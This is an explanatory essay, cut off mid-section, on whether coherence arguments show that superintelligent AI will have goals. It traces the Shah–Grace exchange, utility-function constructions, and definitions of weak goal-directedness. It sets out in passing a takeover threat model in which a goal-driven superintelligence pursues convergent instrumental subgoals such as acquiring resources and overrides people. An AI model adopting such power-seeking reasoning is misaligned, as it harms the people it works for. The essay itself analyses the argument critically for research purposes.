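# What fraction of agents weakly have goals, and what that says about superintelligent systems

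## The claim and its two steps

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger people start from the premise that it will have goals. A system that pursues an outcome hard enough may push aside whatever stands in its way, and a superintelligent system, meaning one that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive tasks, would be very good at doing so. These arguments apply only to systems that have goals, so the share of superintelligent systems they cover can be no larger than the share that have goals at least weakly.

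The question of how large that share is arose from a dispute about rational choice. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) argued that principles of rationality do not show that a superintelligent system must pursue goals. Katja Grace (2021) set out to answer him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. They turned out to agree on most of it, and Grace split the disputed claim into two steps: from being intelligent to having goals in a weak sense, and from there to having them in a strong sense.

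### Expected utility and the fruit trader

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for what the agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an action, take every outcome the action might lead to, multiply its utility by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An expected utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent gives an apple a utility of 10, a pear 6 and no fruit 0. If it must choose between a certain pear and a coin toss that yields an apple or nothing, it takes the pear, because 6 is more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it gave the apple a utility of 14, it would choose the coin toss, because the total would be 7.

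Part of the reason anything should choose this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. One of the axioms is transitivity, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Coherence arguments are meant to explain why an agent should care about satisfying the axioms, which the theorem leaves open. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Grace, describes them as arguments that an entity whose preferences break the axioms is liable to lose things it values. Its example is someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and who prefers any fruit to nothing.

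If this person starts with an apple, they will pay some tiny sum, say a cent, to swap it for a quince, which they like better. They will pay another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. Now they have an apple again and are three cents poorer. If money also buys fruit, they have given up fruit they wanted and got nothing for it. Nothing in their preferences prevents a second round. No utility function could describe these preferences either, since it would need U(apple) > U(pear) > U(quince) > U(apple).

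Philosophers call this a money pump. Shah's general version is that an agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. In the fruit case, keeping the apple is one such alternative.

Coherence arguments concern how an agent's preferences fit together, not what those preferences are. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a standard exposition, begins by granting that liking onions on pizza and liking pineapple are both fine, and only then turns to preferences that run in a circle. The arguments therefore apply only to agents that already have preferences. The fruit trader loses money on the three swaps because the trader cares which fruit is in hand. Something without preferences, such as a fruit bowl, can't be exploited this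 way.

AI Impacts limits coherence arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and allows that some possible entities have no such preferences. When an agent's choices thwart its preferences, the resulting losses create an incentive for greater consistency, whether for the agent, its makers or its competitors. This incentive is called coherence force, and it would not exist for entities without such preferences.

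A more basic objection is that the mathematics does not prove what people cite it for. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that none of the theorems usually cited establishes the general claim about dominated strategies. If that is right, the fruit trader still loses money, but there is no guarantee that every departure from expected utility theory carries a similar penalty. This would weaken the step from weak goals to strong ones. Shah's objection concerned a separate question, whether a given system has any preferences to begin with.

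### The argument Shah opposed

In a comment under Grace's post, Shah wrote out the argument he had meant to attack, which he said he used to hear, in effect, "pretty frequently". Lightly reworded, it runs:

1. By hypothesis, there will be superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow principles of rationality, and so will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. Therefore one can model it as an expected utility maximiser.
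4. Therefore it will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, and kill everyone.

Convergent instrumental subgoals are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to count grains of sand would both benefit from more computers.

The middle of the argument has some force, and Shah himself gave the best reason for it. People should not expect to notice a superintelligent agent being incoherent, because the agent could notice any failure they could, and would fix it if it were worth fixing. The agent should therefore look to humans like an expected utility maximiser. Shah accepted this but objected that it means very little, since any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't infer from the fit alone whether the agent is dangerous.

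He also described how a system might be intelligent and have no goals. In his example, part of a machine predicts the future very accurately and represents how to intervene on the world to get different outcomes. The machine only twitches, and this part has no influence on how it does so. It seems fair to call the machine intelligent, since it has the knowledge a dangerous agent would need, though it is hard to name anything it wants.

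Shah fully agreed that nobody would build the twitching machine, but he noted that this depends on facts about the people who build AI systems, whereas the argument he was attacking claimed to derive goals from intelligence alone. He treated the claim that humans are especially likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate argument and took it up in another post. One could instead define intelligence to include having goals, so that the twitching machine would not count as intelligent. Shah answered that people might then have reason not to build superintelligent AI, because they could build something else that was just as useful and did not carry the same risks.

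### Weakly and strongly having goals

Grace had read him differently. In her post she used "goal-directed" to mean "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely", and her version of the argument under attack began with an agent that already cares about things. In that version, whatever an agent cares about, it does best by its own lights if it gives those things consistent values and maximises the expected total. The next premise is that advanced AI will tend to do better rather than worse by its own lights. The conclusion is that it will roughly maximise expected utility, which is much the same as being goal-directed.

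She defended this with a probabilistic argument. Even if coherence considerations rule out no behaviour, they may still make some behaviours more likely than others, because an agent whose preferences conflict has a reason to resolve the conflict. She concluded that there is a force of unknown strength towards goal-directedness in advanced AI, but not that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He thought her argument "goes through fine" if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably fairly simple, but this assumes goal-directedness from the start. He mentioned a talk that seems to derive danger from rationality alone, though a careful listener will notice that the speaker has given the imagined AI goals by programming it with "objects of concern".

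Grace then asked whether she had understood him, and proposed two definitions. A system weakly has goals if it "has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes". She glossed this as taking aspects of outcomes into account in decisions in some way. A system strongly has goals if it "pursues outcomes consistently and effectively", which she equated with making decisions that maximise expected utility. With these she restated the argument:

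1. By hypothesis, there will be superintelligent machines.
2. They will weakly have goals.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to reform into an expected utility maximiser, that is, to strongly have goals.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

She took Shah to reject the claim that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals, but to accept that the rest of the argument follows if that claim is true. "Yes, that's basically right," he answered. He added that he wanted to draw attention to the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals", which he thought was relatively weak in the arguments people were making at the time. He said he did not know how strong the effect in the remaining step was.

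The machine in Shah's example twitches but wants nothing. Grace described another, which twitches because it has flickering and perhaps conflicting urges toward different outcomes. An onlooker could not tell them apart. Yet Grace's machine weakly has goals, and has some reason to settle its conflicts and pursue an outcome more systematically, while Shah's has no conflicts to settle. Grace suspected that the coherence force vanishes when goal-directedness is zero, so it matters a great deal which agents have more than zero.

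The exchange offers very little support for the claim that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals. Grace wrote that they would "for various reasons", tentatively suggested that doing something at all might be enough, and noted that other arguments probably belonged there. This reads as a placeholder, which is fair enough in a comment meant to find out what someone else thought. But if doing anything at all counts as weakly having a goal, the claim becomes trivially true, since everything qualifies, including Shah's idle predictor. The next step then becomes much harder to believe, because it has to hold even for things with no conflicting drives to reform.

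On balance, Shah agreed that a superintelligent system would care about things, but he found this much less obvious than others did and thought it depended on how people built the system. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system (a program that works from rules and facts gathered from human specialists) would not care about anything, and he saw no reason to have ruled out in advance that expert systems would lead to general intelligence. He called it "at best questionable" whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, could be said to care about things.

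Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the step from weak to strong goals in a comment under Grace's post. He said he did not know what it meant to claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and doubted that anyone did, though he did not think the claim false. He compared utility to the health points of video game characters. One can prove theorems about health points, and they plainly have something to do with health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver to maximise them would go badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that health points were the best way to triage patients would be a real advance, even with words like "damage" left undefined. Ngo agreed that it would help with triage, but he worried about using the idea at a level of detail where nobody has defined it. The same worry applies to weak goals,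 because Grace's "some sort of drive" is an intuitive phrase, and anyone who wants to count the systems that have one must first make it more exact.

### Where the fraction comes in

Later in the thread, Grace tried to work out why she and Shah had misunderstood each other. She had taken him to be examining an argument from "any kind of agent" to a strongly goal-directed one, and finding it inadequate. She had thought that any kind of agent includes some that the coherence force will affect and some that it won't, so the argument should yield "a partial/probabilistic move toward goal direction". She now thought he had meant only to discuss "what fraction of existing things are weakly goal directed".

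That last phrase is her paraphrase. Shah called her comment helpful and said he would think about how to clarify his post, but he did not adopt the word "fraction". His own claim was that a system's being intelligent does not logically entail that it cares about anything. One possible intelligent system without goals is enough to make that true, so the claim is compatible with almost any fraction. Neither he nor Grace estimated the fraction. The only percentage in their comments is in Shah's mock argument "VNM theorem, therefore 99%", and he doubted that people were really reasoning like that.

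Some of the confusion came from the word "imply". Shah's post originally had "do not imply" in its title, as the 2019 reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* shows. In the 2021 thread, Rob Bensinger pointed out that "imply" tends to be probabilistic in ordinary speech, while Shah meant it in the logical sense, and suggested "entail". The title now uses "entail".

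Grace summarized the state of the question for AI Impacts in April 2021, and Shah told her the summary looked good to him. In it, she denies that coherence arguments show advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed, but she finds some pressure in that direction, "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". That minimal level is the weak condition, and she does not estimate there how many systems meet it.

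Estimating the fraction would require deciding how much of a drive is enough to count, how to tell whether a particular system has it, which agents to include, and whether to count them equally. How precise the estimate must be depends on whether the argument is about every superintelligent system, most of them, or only some.

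## Deciding whether the argument must be certain, probabilistic or partial

A system weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something at least sometimes. Before counting such systems, it helps to know what kind of argument the count is meant to support. An argument that every superintelligent system must have goals fails if there is a single possible exception. An argument that such systems will probably have goals can survive exceptions if they are rare. And something could push systems toward stronger goals even if no system ever becomes fully goal-directed.

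Shah was attacking the claim of certainty, and he did it with a short piece of mathematics.

### A utility function for every policy

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in every situation it could meet. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah takes a situation to be a whole history, meaning everything that has happened so far. He then shows how to write down, for any policy at all, a utility function that the policy maximises. If h is a history and a is an action, let

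U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives this utility at every step. Following the policy gives it 1 each time, which is the maximum, so no other policy can do better.

Suppose a robot twitches left on odd steps and right on even steps, and a utility function gives one point for each step on which an agent does what this robot would do. Over three steps, the robot earns 3. A robot that always twitches left earns 2, because it matches on the first and third steps, and one that sits still earns 0. The same method would produce an equally well-fitting utility function for a chess program, or for a rock, which does nothing after every history.

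Shah noted that others had given the construction before him. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, used a similar construction for a different purpose, to show that some reward function would make an agent behave as its user intends, provided such behaviour is possible. They took H to be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and defined a reward function that gives the agent reward every few steps if and only if its history is in H.

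The difference between scoring the latest action and scoring the whole history matters when an agent can end its own run. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch once and then switch itself off, but to keep twitching if it finds itself still running. Under Shah's U, this policy scores 2. A robot that departs from this policy could twitch, leave the switch alone, and then twitch ten more times. It would score 1 for the first twitch, 0 for ignoring the switch, and 10 for the later twitches, because the original policy prescribes each of them after that history. The total is 11, so the original policy no longer maximises U.

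The other version fixes this. H contains only the histories that the original policy would produce, and the robot gets a reward at each step only if its history so far is in H. The disobedient robot then gets nothing after the first step. For agents that never stop running, either version works. So Shah is still right that for any policy, some utility function fits.

Leike and colleagues proved that a suitable reward function exists, but acknowledged that this established little. They still had to ask whether a learned model could represent that function, and whether the model could learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

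The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exclude none of these policies because Shah lets outcomes be entire histories. The fruit trader who paid three cents to end up with the same apple looked irrational because the last apple counted as the same outcome as the first. If outcomes are histories, holding an apple after three swaps is a different outcome from holding one without ever having traded, and someone might prefer it. Grace describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not pumped the traveller for money, since the traveller may have wanted to visit Paris and come back.

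*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states this formally. If outcomes are histories, the gambles that follow from two different actions share no outcomes, because each history includes the action the agent took. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore never sees it rank the same outcomes in two incompatible ways.

Shah allowed that the axioms become more interesting if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment. Then an agent that ends up in the same place with less money may have lost something. But snapshots can't capture everything people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise, which depends on what they said earlier. He also saw no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be defined over snapshots.

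Later writers have largely accepted the point. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that utility maximisation can describe even an "agent" that does nothing. They conclude that people can learn little from expected utility theory alone about what goals an advanced system will pursue, and add that stronger results typically need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions are allowed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) includes the important proviso that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour *if* one applies it to trajectories or histories of actions.

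### What the construction refutes

Shah gave three examples of agents that maximise expected utility without pursuing anything in the ordinary sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a policy assigning a randomly generated action to each history.

If a merchant offers the letter-A agent a quince in return for its apple and a cent, and the agent's options are "accept" and "decline", it accepts. It also accepts every later swap until it has no money left. A person who behaved like this would have been more or less robbed, but the agent didn't want the money, and it has done perfectly under the utility function Shah constructs for it. Shah concluded that there is no particular way to exploit such agents, and that the notion of exploitation makes little sense for the twitching robot and the random-policy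 agent.

Shah objected to finding out what these agents prefer by asking how they would choose between two histories if they had plenty of time to think, because the same test would assign preferences to a thermostat or a rock. Anyone who says a rock can't choose needs an account of choosing that includes AI systems and excludes rocks. Inferring preferences from an agent's observed behaviour doesn't help either, because it gives U again.

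The construction also shows that a superintelligent system can maximise a slightly wrong utility function without causing a catastrophe, contrary to a common worry. Shah points out that the danger depends on the kind of function. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this error is a sore toe. The worry makes sense when the error concerns some high-level concept that the system pursues everywhere, but functions of that sort are a small subset of utility functions, and satisfying the axioms doesn't imply that a system has one.

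The inference from "this system is intelligent" to "it has goals" therefore fails when it relies on expected utility. Every policy maximises some utility function, including policies that pursue no goal, so showing that a system maximises a utility function doesn't show that it has a goal. Adam Bales reaches a related conclusion in his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*. According to Harris's summary, using expected utility to predict what AI will do requires that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what expected utility maximisers do. Bales argues that all three claims are false. Shah's construction bears mainly on the last.

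The construction doesn't change how likely agents are to have goals. In his own post, Shah expected that an agent known to maximise an *explicitly represented* utility function would be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that a system can store and consult has to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goals.

Physical limits also rule out some aimless policies. A policy that fixes a random action for every history needs an enormous table. If ten observations are possible at each step, there are 10^80 possible sequences of observations after eighty steps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the letter-A agent is also aimless, and it needs about one line of code. The difficulty of building an aimless policy therefore varies too much to give a general reason to expect goals.

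The premise that powerful agents follow the axioms is weaker when stated carefully. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page from an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, claims only that, other things being equal, people should not think they can predict any particular violation of the axioms by such an agent. Because this claim is about what people can predict, it allows that an agent may look coherent to them and still be incoherent in ways they can't foresee.

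### Grace's two replies

Grace accepted the mathematics but objected to the conclusions people drew from it. She first replied that coherence can change how likely behaviours are without ruling any out, and that an argument about logical implication leaves this out. For example, learning that someone grew up in Norway makes it more likely that they can ski, but doesn't guarantee it.

This reply doesn't get far alone, and she saw why. Let G mean that an agent is goal-directed and M mean that its behaviour maximises some utility function. By Shah's construction M is true of every agent, so P(M) and P(M | G) are both 1. Bayes's rule then gives

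P(G | M) = P(M | G) × P(G) / P(M) = P(G).

Learning M gives no evidence, logical or probabilistic, about which kind of agent one has, because M is true of all agents. Learning that an agent is coherent can change the probabilities only if coherence means something that some agents have and others lack.

Her second reply is that an agent may look coherent from outside but have conflicting preferences inside, and that whether it will change depends on those preferences. Her example is a creature called Alex, which resembles the conflicted twitching machine she later described to Shah. Some utility function fits Alex's twitching perfectly, but not all of Alex's actual preferences favour twitching. If Alex can notice the conflict and act on it, it will, and its behaviour will then change.

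A more ordinary example is a program she calls Assistant-Bot, which handles purchases for its user. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for a membership that can't be used in the morning, although the basic one cost $5.

An onlooker could explain all of this by saying that the program might like agreeing to things or talking to the gym's sales program. But if it only wants its user to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, then it is giving away money for nothing when it would prefer to keep it. That is a reason for it to change.

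Grace uses an example of two couples in parked cars to argue that it makes sense to speak of preferences inside a system, apart from what it does. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the first will probably stay where it is, while the second may drive off once the couple agree. The preferences inside each car affect what happens later, even though the cars' behavior doesn't yet reveal them.

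The example is persuasive partly because the parts of the car's "mind" are people, and everyone knows how to find out what people want. Ngo pressed this point in a comment under Grace's post. He noted that her footnote on what counts as a preference relies on behaviour, roughly on whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. If preferences come from behaviour, he argued, her account is open to the objection Shah had already made.

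Looking at more behaviour doesn't help, because Shah's construction starts from the whole policy, which already covers what the agent would do in every circumstance. Limiting which outcomes count would help, and Adam Shimi suggested something like this in the same thread. He thought it was a mistake to treat every utility function as equally meaningful, because a function that encodes only one exact trajectory doesn't look like a goal. He expected that restricting the set of functions, in part by thinking about how minds work, would capture most of what matters about goal-directedness. Ngo was doubtful and compared the project to early AI researchers' failed attempts to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms, though he called the analogy loose.

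A further reason not to rely on behaviour is that many pairings of a goal with a model of the world produce the same behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that, without further assumptions, it is therefore impossible even in principle to recover an agent's goal and model together from behaviour alone. Someone who walks into the rain without an umbrella may think it is dry outside, or may like getting wet.

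This result confirms Grace's claim that a system's behavior doesn't determine what is going on inside it, but for the same reason, nobody can tell from behavior alone that Alex has conflicting preferences. Grace's second reply shows that coherence *could* change the probabilities. To say that it does, and by how much, one would need to know how many systems resemble Alex and how many resemble Shah's robot, which has no preferences that could conflict.

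Shah replied that he had not been estimating a probability. He didn't think his argument in isolation should strongly change anyone's estimate of how likely people are to build goal-directed systems. He saw it "more as a constraint on what arguments you can supply" for the view that they will. Anyone who was relying on the theorem alone needs another reason to expect such systems, such as companies wanting to sell programs that finish whole jobs.

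Grace had partly anticipated this. She wrote in her post that Shah may have meant only that a system could logically be coherent without seeming goal-directed, so people could build one if they tried hard, and she agreed with that. But she objected that readers often took his argument as relevant to whether advanced AI will *tend* to be goal-directed. Bensinger blamed the word "imply" for the confusion. One of the titles he suggested was "Coherence theorems do not entail goal-directed behavior on their own", which is close to what Shah had meant. The post's current title uses "entail" but leaves out "on their own".

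The claim about entailment and the claim about tendency are compatible, and AI Impacts lists them under separate headings. Most of the apparent disagreement between Shah and Grace disappears when the two claims are compared.

### The partial and probabilistic readings

Grace expected coherence to produce a "partial/probabilistic" move toward goal-directedness, which could mean two different things. Coherence could move each affected agent part of the way toward strongly having goals, that is, toward pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively, or it could make an agent more likely to end up strongly having goals, so that some agents do and others do not.

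Suppose one could score goal-directedness from 0 to 1, and an agent strongly has goals if it scores at least 0.9. In this invented example, six of ten agents weakly have goals and score 0.4, while the other four score 0. If the force vanishes at zero, as Grace suspects, those four stay at 0.

| | At the start | Partial reading | Probabilistic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents with weak goals | all at 0.4 | all at 0.6 | two at 1.0, four at 0.4 |
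| Four agents without goals | all at 0 | all at 0 | all at 0 |
| Average score | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Agents that strongly have goals | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average rises by 0.12 on both readings. On the partial reading, no agent strongly has goals afterwards, while on the probabilistic reading, two do. Someone who knew only that these agents had become more goal-directed on average couldn't tell which had happened.

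The average would also be 0.36 if three of the six agents rose to 1.0 and the other three fell to 0.2, and three agents would then strongly have goals. Grace thought this sort of pattern unlikely. She guessed that agents "generally" become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, rather than only on average, with individual agents about as likely to become less goal-directed as more.

Her reason was that reform tends to leave an agent much as it was, only less conflicted. She imagined a creature that couldn't decide whether a red ball was worth ten blue balls or fifteen. It would more likely settle on twelve than develop a passion for riding dolphins. In a world with lots of balls and no dolphins, a creature that settled on twelve would waste less and get more of what it already wanted, whereas even a coherent dolphin-lover might achieve very little.

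This reasoning fits the partial reading best, since it describes small corrections to agents that remain recognisably the same. Competition, by contrast, can change the mix of agents without changing any individual agent, because some disappear and others multiply. Levine writes that competition "may" select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Selection of this kind changes the share of agents that strongly have goals, so it belongs with the probabilistic reading.

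Over time, the partial reading can also lead to agents that strongly have goals, as the probabilistic reading does. If the force raised the six agents by 0.2 twice more, from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 1.0, all six would strongly have goals, which is more than the probabilistic reading produced. But the force may stop before then. In the old argument as Grace reconstructs it, without endorsing it, advanced AI becomes coherent only up to the point where further coherence isn't worthwhile. If that point came at 0.8, none of the six would ever strongly have goals on the partial reading.

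### What each claim about AI needs

The claim that *every* superintelligent system will have goals, simply because it is superintelligent, requires that superintelligence entail having goals. Shah's construction shows that coherence arguments don't establish this. A large fraction isn't enough either, because even if 999 systems in a thousand weakly had goals, the remaining one would be a counterexample. The fraction also has no bearing on Shah's claim that a superintelligent system without goals is possible.

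Claims about *most* superintelligent systems, or about what the first one will probably be like, need the probabilistic reading. If only systems that weakly have goals can come to strongly have them, then

P(strong) = P(weak) × P(strong | weak).

In the illustration, this product is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. If only one agent in ten weakly had goals, the same chance of moving up would give about 0.03. An argument that establishes only one of these factors therefore establishes very little about the product.

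The claim that *at least one* system will strongly have goals needs much less support. If each of ten systems has an independent 0.2 probability of strongly having goals, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. Independence is a generous assumption, though. If all ten came from the same training method and turned out alike, the chance would be only 0.2. Someone who thinks one such system would be enough for a disaster should therefore care about how similar the systems are as well as the fraction.

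The partial reading is enough for the claim that AI systems will be *more* goal-directed than they would otherwise have been. Grace reached this kind of conclusion when she guessed that coherence forces favour moving toward goal-directedness, "and therefore at least weakly toward risk". Whether the step from goal-directedness to risk holds depends on how harm relates to the score. If harm grows steadily with goal-directedness, then six agents moving from 0.4 to 0.6 become more dangerous, regardless of how many score above 0.9. If a system becomes dangerous only when it pursues an outcome consistently enough to overcome obstacles, the same move might add no danger.

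## Deciding what counts as weakly having a goal

The fraction of systems that weakly have goals depends first on how much of a drive a system needs. Grace's loosest suggestion is that doing anything at all might be enough. By that standard even a rock on a beach counts, because it warms in the sun and presses on the sand, so the fraction is one. This answer follows from the definition without examining any system, and it doesn't help predict what any system will do next.

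Htarlov, a commenter under Grace's post, defended a bar almost as low. Htarlov argued that a system designed to do something must at least care about doing it, so GPT-3 cares in a broad sense about following its prompt. The same argument would apply to simple tools, such as a tin opener.

### Decisions, outcomes and new circumstances

Grace's own interpretation was stricter. A system weakly has goals if it takes aspects of outcomes into account in its decisions in some way. This excludes the rock, which makes no decisions, and includes a chess program that compares the positions its moves could lead to. It probably excludes an expert system for diagnosing diseases, which may link a fever and a stiff neck to meningitis but doesn't need any rules about what happens to the patient afterwards. Shah found it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything.

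Simple control systems are harder to classify. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold. It reacts to the current temperature, which depends partly on its earlier actions, but it never compares what would happen with the heating on and with it off. A bacterium is similar. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe how *E. coli* swims in a straight line, turns in a random direction, and swims again, with longer straight runs when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Whether this counts as taking outcomes into account "in some way" depends on how broadly one reads the phrase.

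Shah proposes a stricter test in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He argues that when people say an agent has a goal, they mean to predict what it will do in circumstances it hasn't met before. He compares two players of noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, an algorithm that searches the possible continuations of the game and assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to almost anyone, so only the minimax player seems to be trying to win.

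He had to restrict what could count as a goal. "Human well-being" should count, but "follow this exact policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, and he admitted that he didn't know how to draw the line in theory. Without a line, every policy would count as weakly having a goal, because his own construction gives every policy a utility function that predicts it perfectly.

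Whether an agent weakly has a goal also depends on which new circumstances count. Most chess programs can't search to the end of the game, so they stop early and score the position with a formula tuned to ordinary chess. Such a program still plays well in positions nobody has seen before. But if the rules changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game, the formula would steer it toward bad positions until its search could reach the end of the game. The program passes if "new circumstances" means new positions, but may fail if it means new rules.

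The bacterium raises a different difficulty, because it does better against the bar if we describe its goal narrowly. In the experiment that Lee and McShea analysed, the chemical that attracted *E. coli* was one it can't metabolise. An observer who thought the bacteria wanted food would have expected them to ignore the chemical, whereas one who thought they wanted to go where it was more concentrated would have been right. Similarly, a thermostat with an ice pack on its sensor will overheat the house. An observer would predict this if they took its goal to be keeping the sensor at 20 degrees, but not if they took it to be keeping the house at 20 degrees.

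Shah also changed his mind about how to classify agents that act in a goal-directed way only because they are looking to another agent, such as an assistant that does whatever its user would approve of. A note in his post excludes them, but readers objected that doing what someone likes is a goal like any other. In a later reply he said he would no longer call such agents "not goal-directed", though he still thought the distinction important. If a large share of AI systems are assistants, the fraction that weakly have goals could depend heavily on whether these agents count.

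### The intentional stance

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, whether a system has a goal depends only on whether attributing one helps to predict its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the stance as one of several levels of explanation. An observer can explain a system by its physics or its design, and can turn to beliefs and goals when the system is too complex for either. On this view, a reason is the best explanation someone could give for an action, and need not be a cause inside the agent.

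Nobody can predict a chess program's next move by tracing every instruction, but an opponent can often predict it by asking which move is best. The stance is therefore useful for the chess program, as it is for people and companies. It adds little for a thermostat, whose design is easy to describe, or for a bacterium, if the rule "swim further when the chemical is getting stronger" is enough to predict its movement.

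Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because several explanations in terms of goals can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. A fraction based on such explanations would then depend on the observers as well as the systems. Shah gives an example of how an observer's knowledge matters. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. People who know this can guess that it never met opponents who stand still to turn invisible, and that it will probably play badly against them. They couldn't predict this just by assuming that the program is trying to win.

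As people learned more about how AI systems work, they would need goals to explain fewer of them, so the fraction would fall even though the systems had not changed. That is a serious drawback for an argument about what those systems will do to the world.

### Returning to a path

Philosophers of biology have paid more attention to how things move. They often mention two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the ability to return to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity is the ability to find a path to the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea give the example of a homing torpedo. A passing pod of whales may draw it off course, but it turns back towards the target ship when they have gone, and it could also have found the ship had it started from the south or the west.

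A ball in a bowl does much the same. It rolls back after a push, and it ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it starts. Ernest Nagel's account relied on both properties, but Lee and McShea report that he excluded the ball because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. In the torpedo, by contrast, a change in the direction of the sound sets off a series of adjustments that turns the rudder.

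Francis Heylighen uses a different rule that also excludes the ball. He counts only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that must keep using energy to stay as they are. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) points out that this also excludes Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns move about, because it has no overt variable for energy. Yet Lenia satisfies many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness. Heylighen's rule might therefore exclude some software as well as the ball.

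Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, since gravity directs it towards the bottom. They deny that the rock has agency, which on their view requires one part of a thing to direct another, as when a bacterium controls the flagellum that propels it. This is consistent, but anyone who used their notion of goal-directedness as the test for weakly having a goal would have to count everything that falls.

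Alex Flint reached a similar place from the study of optimisation. In *The ground of optimization* he defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of targets, and goes on doing so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by reducing (x² − 2)² in small steps. At each step it replaces x with

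x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

From x = 1 the program moves to 1.004 and keeps rising towards 1.414. If someone changes x to 3 while it runs, the next value is 2.916, and the program moves back down towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such an interruption. Flint treats every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, which is too broad, because from −3 the program ends at −1.414 and from 0 it doesn't move. Even without such starting points, the basin is much larger than the target.

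On his definition, a team building a house is an optimising system, since the builders will replace a wall that someone removes. A ball in a valley is one too. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A rock on a beach isn't either, because it stays a rock but doesn't move towards anything. He describes a continuous range between the ball alone and the ball with a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but the robot would lift it over.

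Flint says that optimising systems are a larger class than goal-directed agents, and he puts trees in the first class but not the second. He didn't offer his definition of optimising systems as a test for having goals, so someone who uses it as the bar for weak goals is counting things he would leave out.

The definition also applies to a whole system, including whatever the system acts on. Flint thinks it generally makes no sense to ask which part is doing the optimising, and gives the example of a person's liver, which the person needs in order to earn money but which isn't pursuing money. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent. An expert system on its own answers a question and stops. Together with a doctor who acts on its answers and keeps checking the patient,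 it forms a system that moves a sick person towards health.

### A goal stored inside

A person may search for the Holy Grail all their life, even though there is no Grail, so they can't get any signal from it or make progress toward it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used such cases to argue against feedback-based accounts of goals. A natural reply is that the goal is in the person's head, and that a system has a goal if some internal state represents one.

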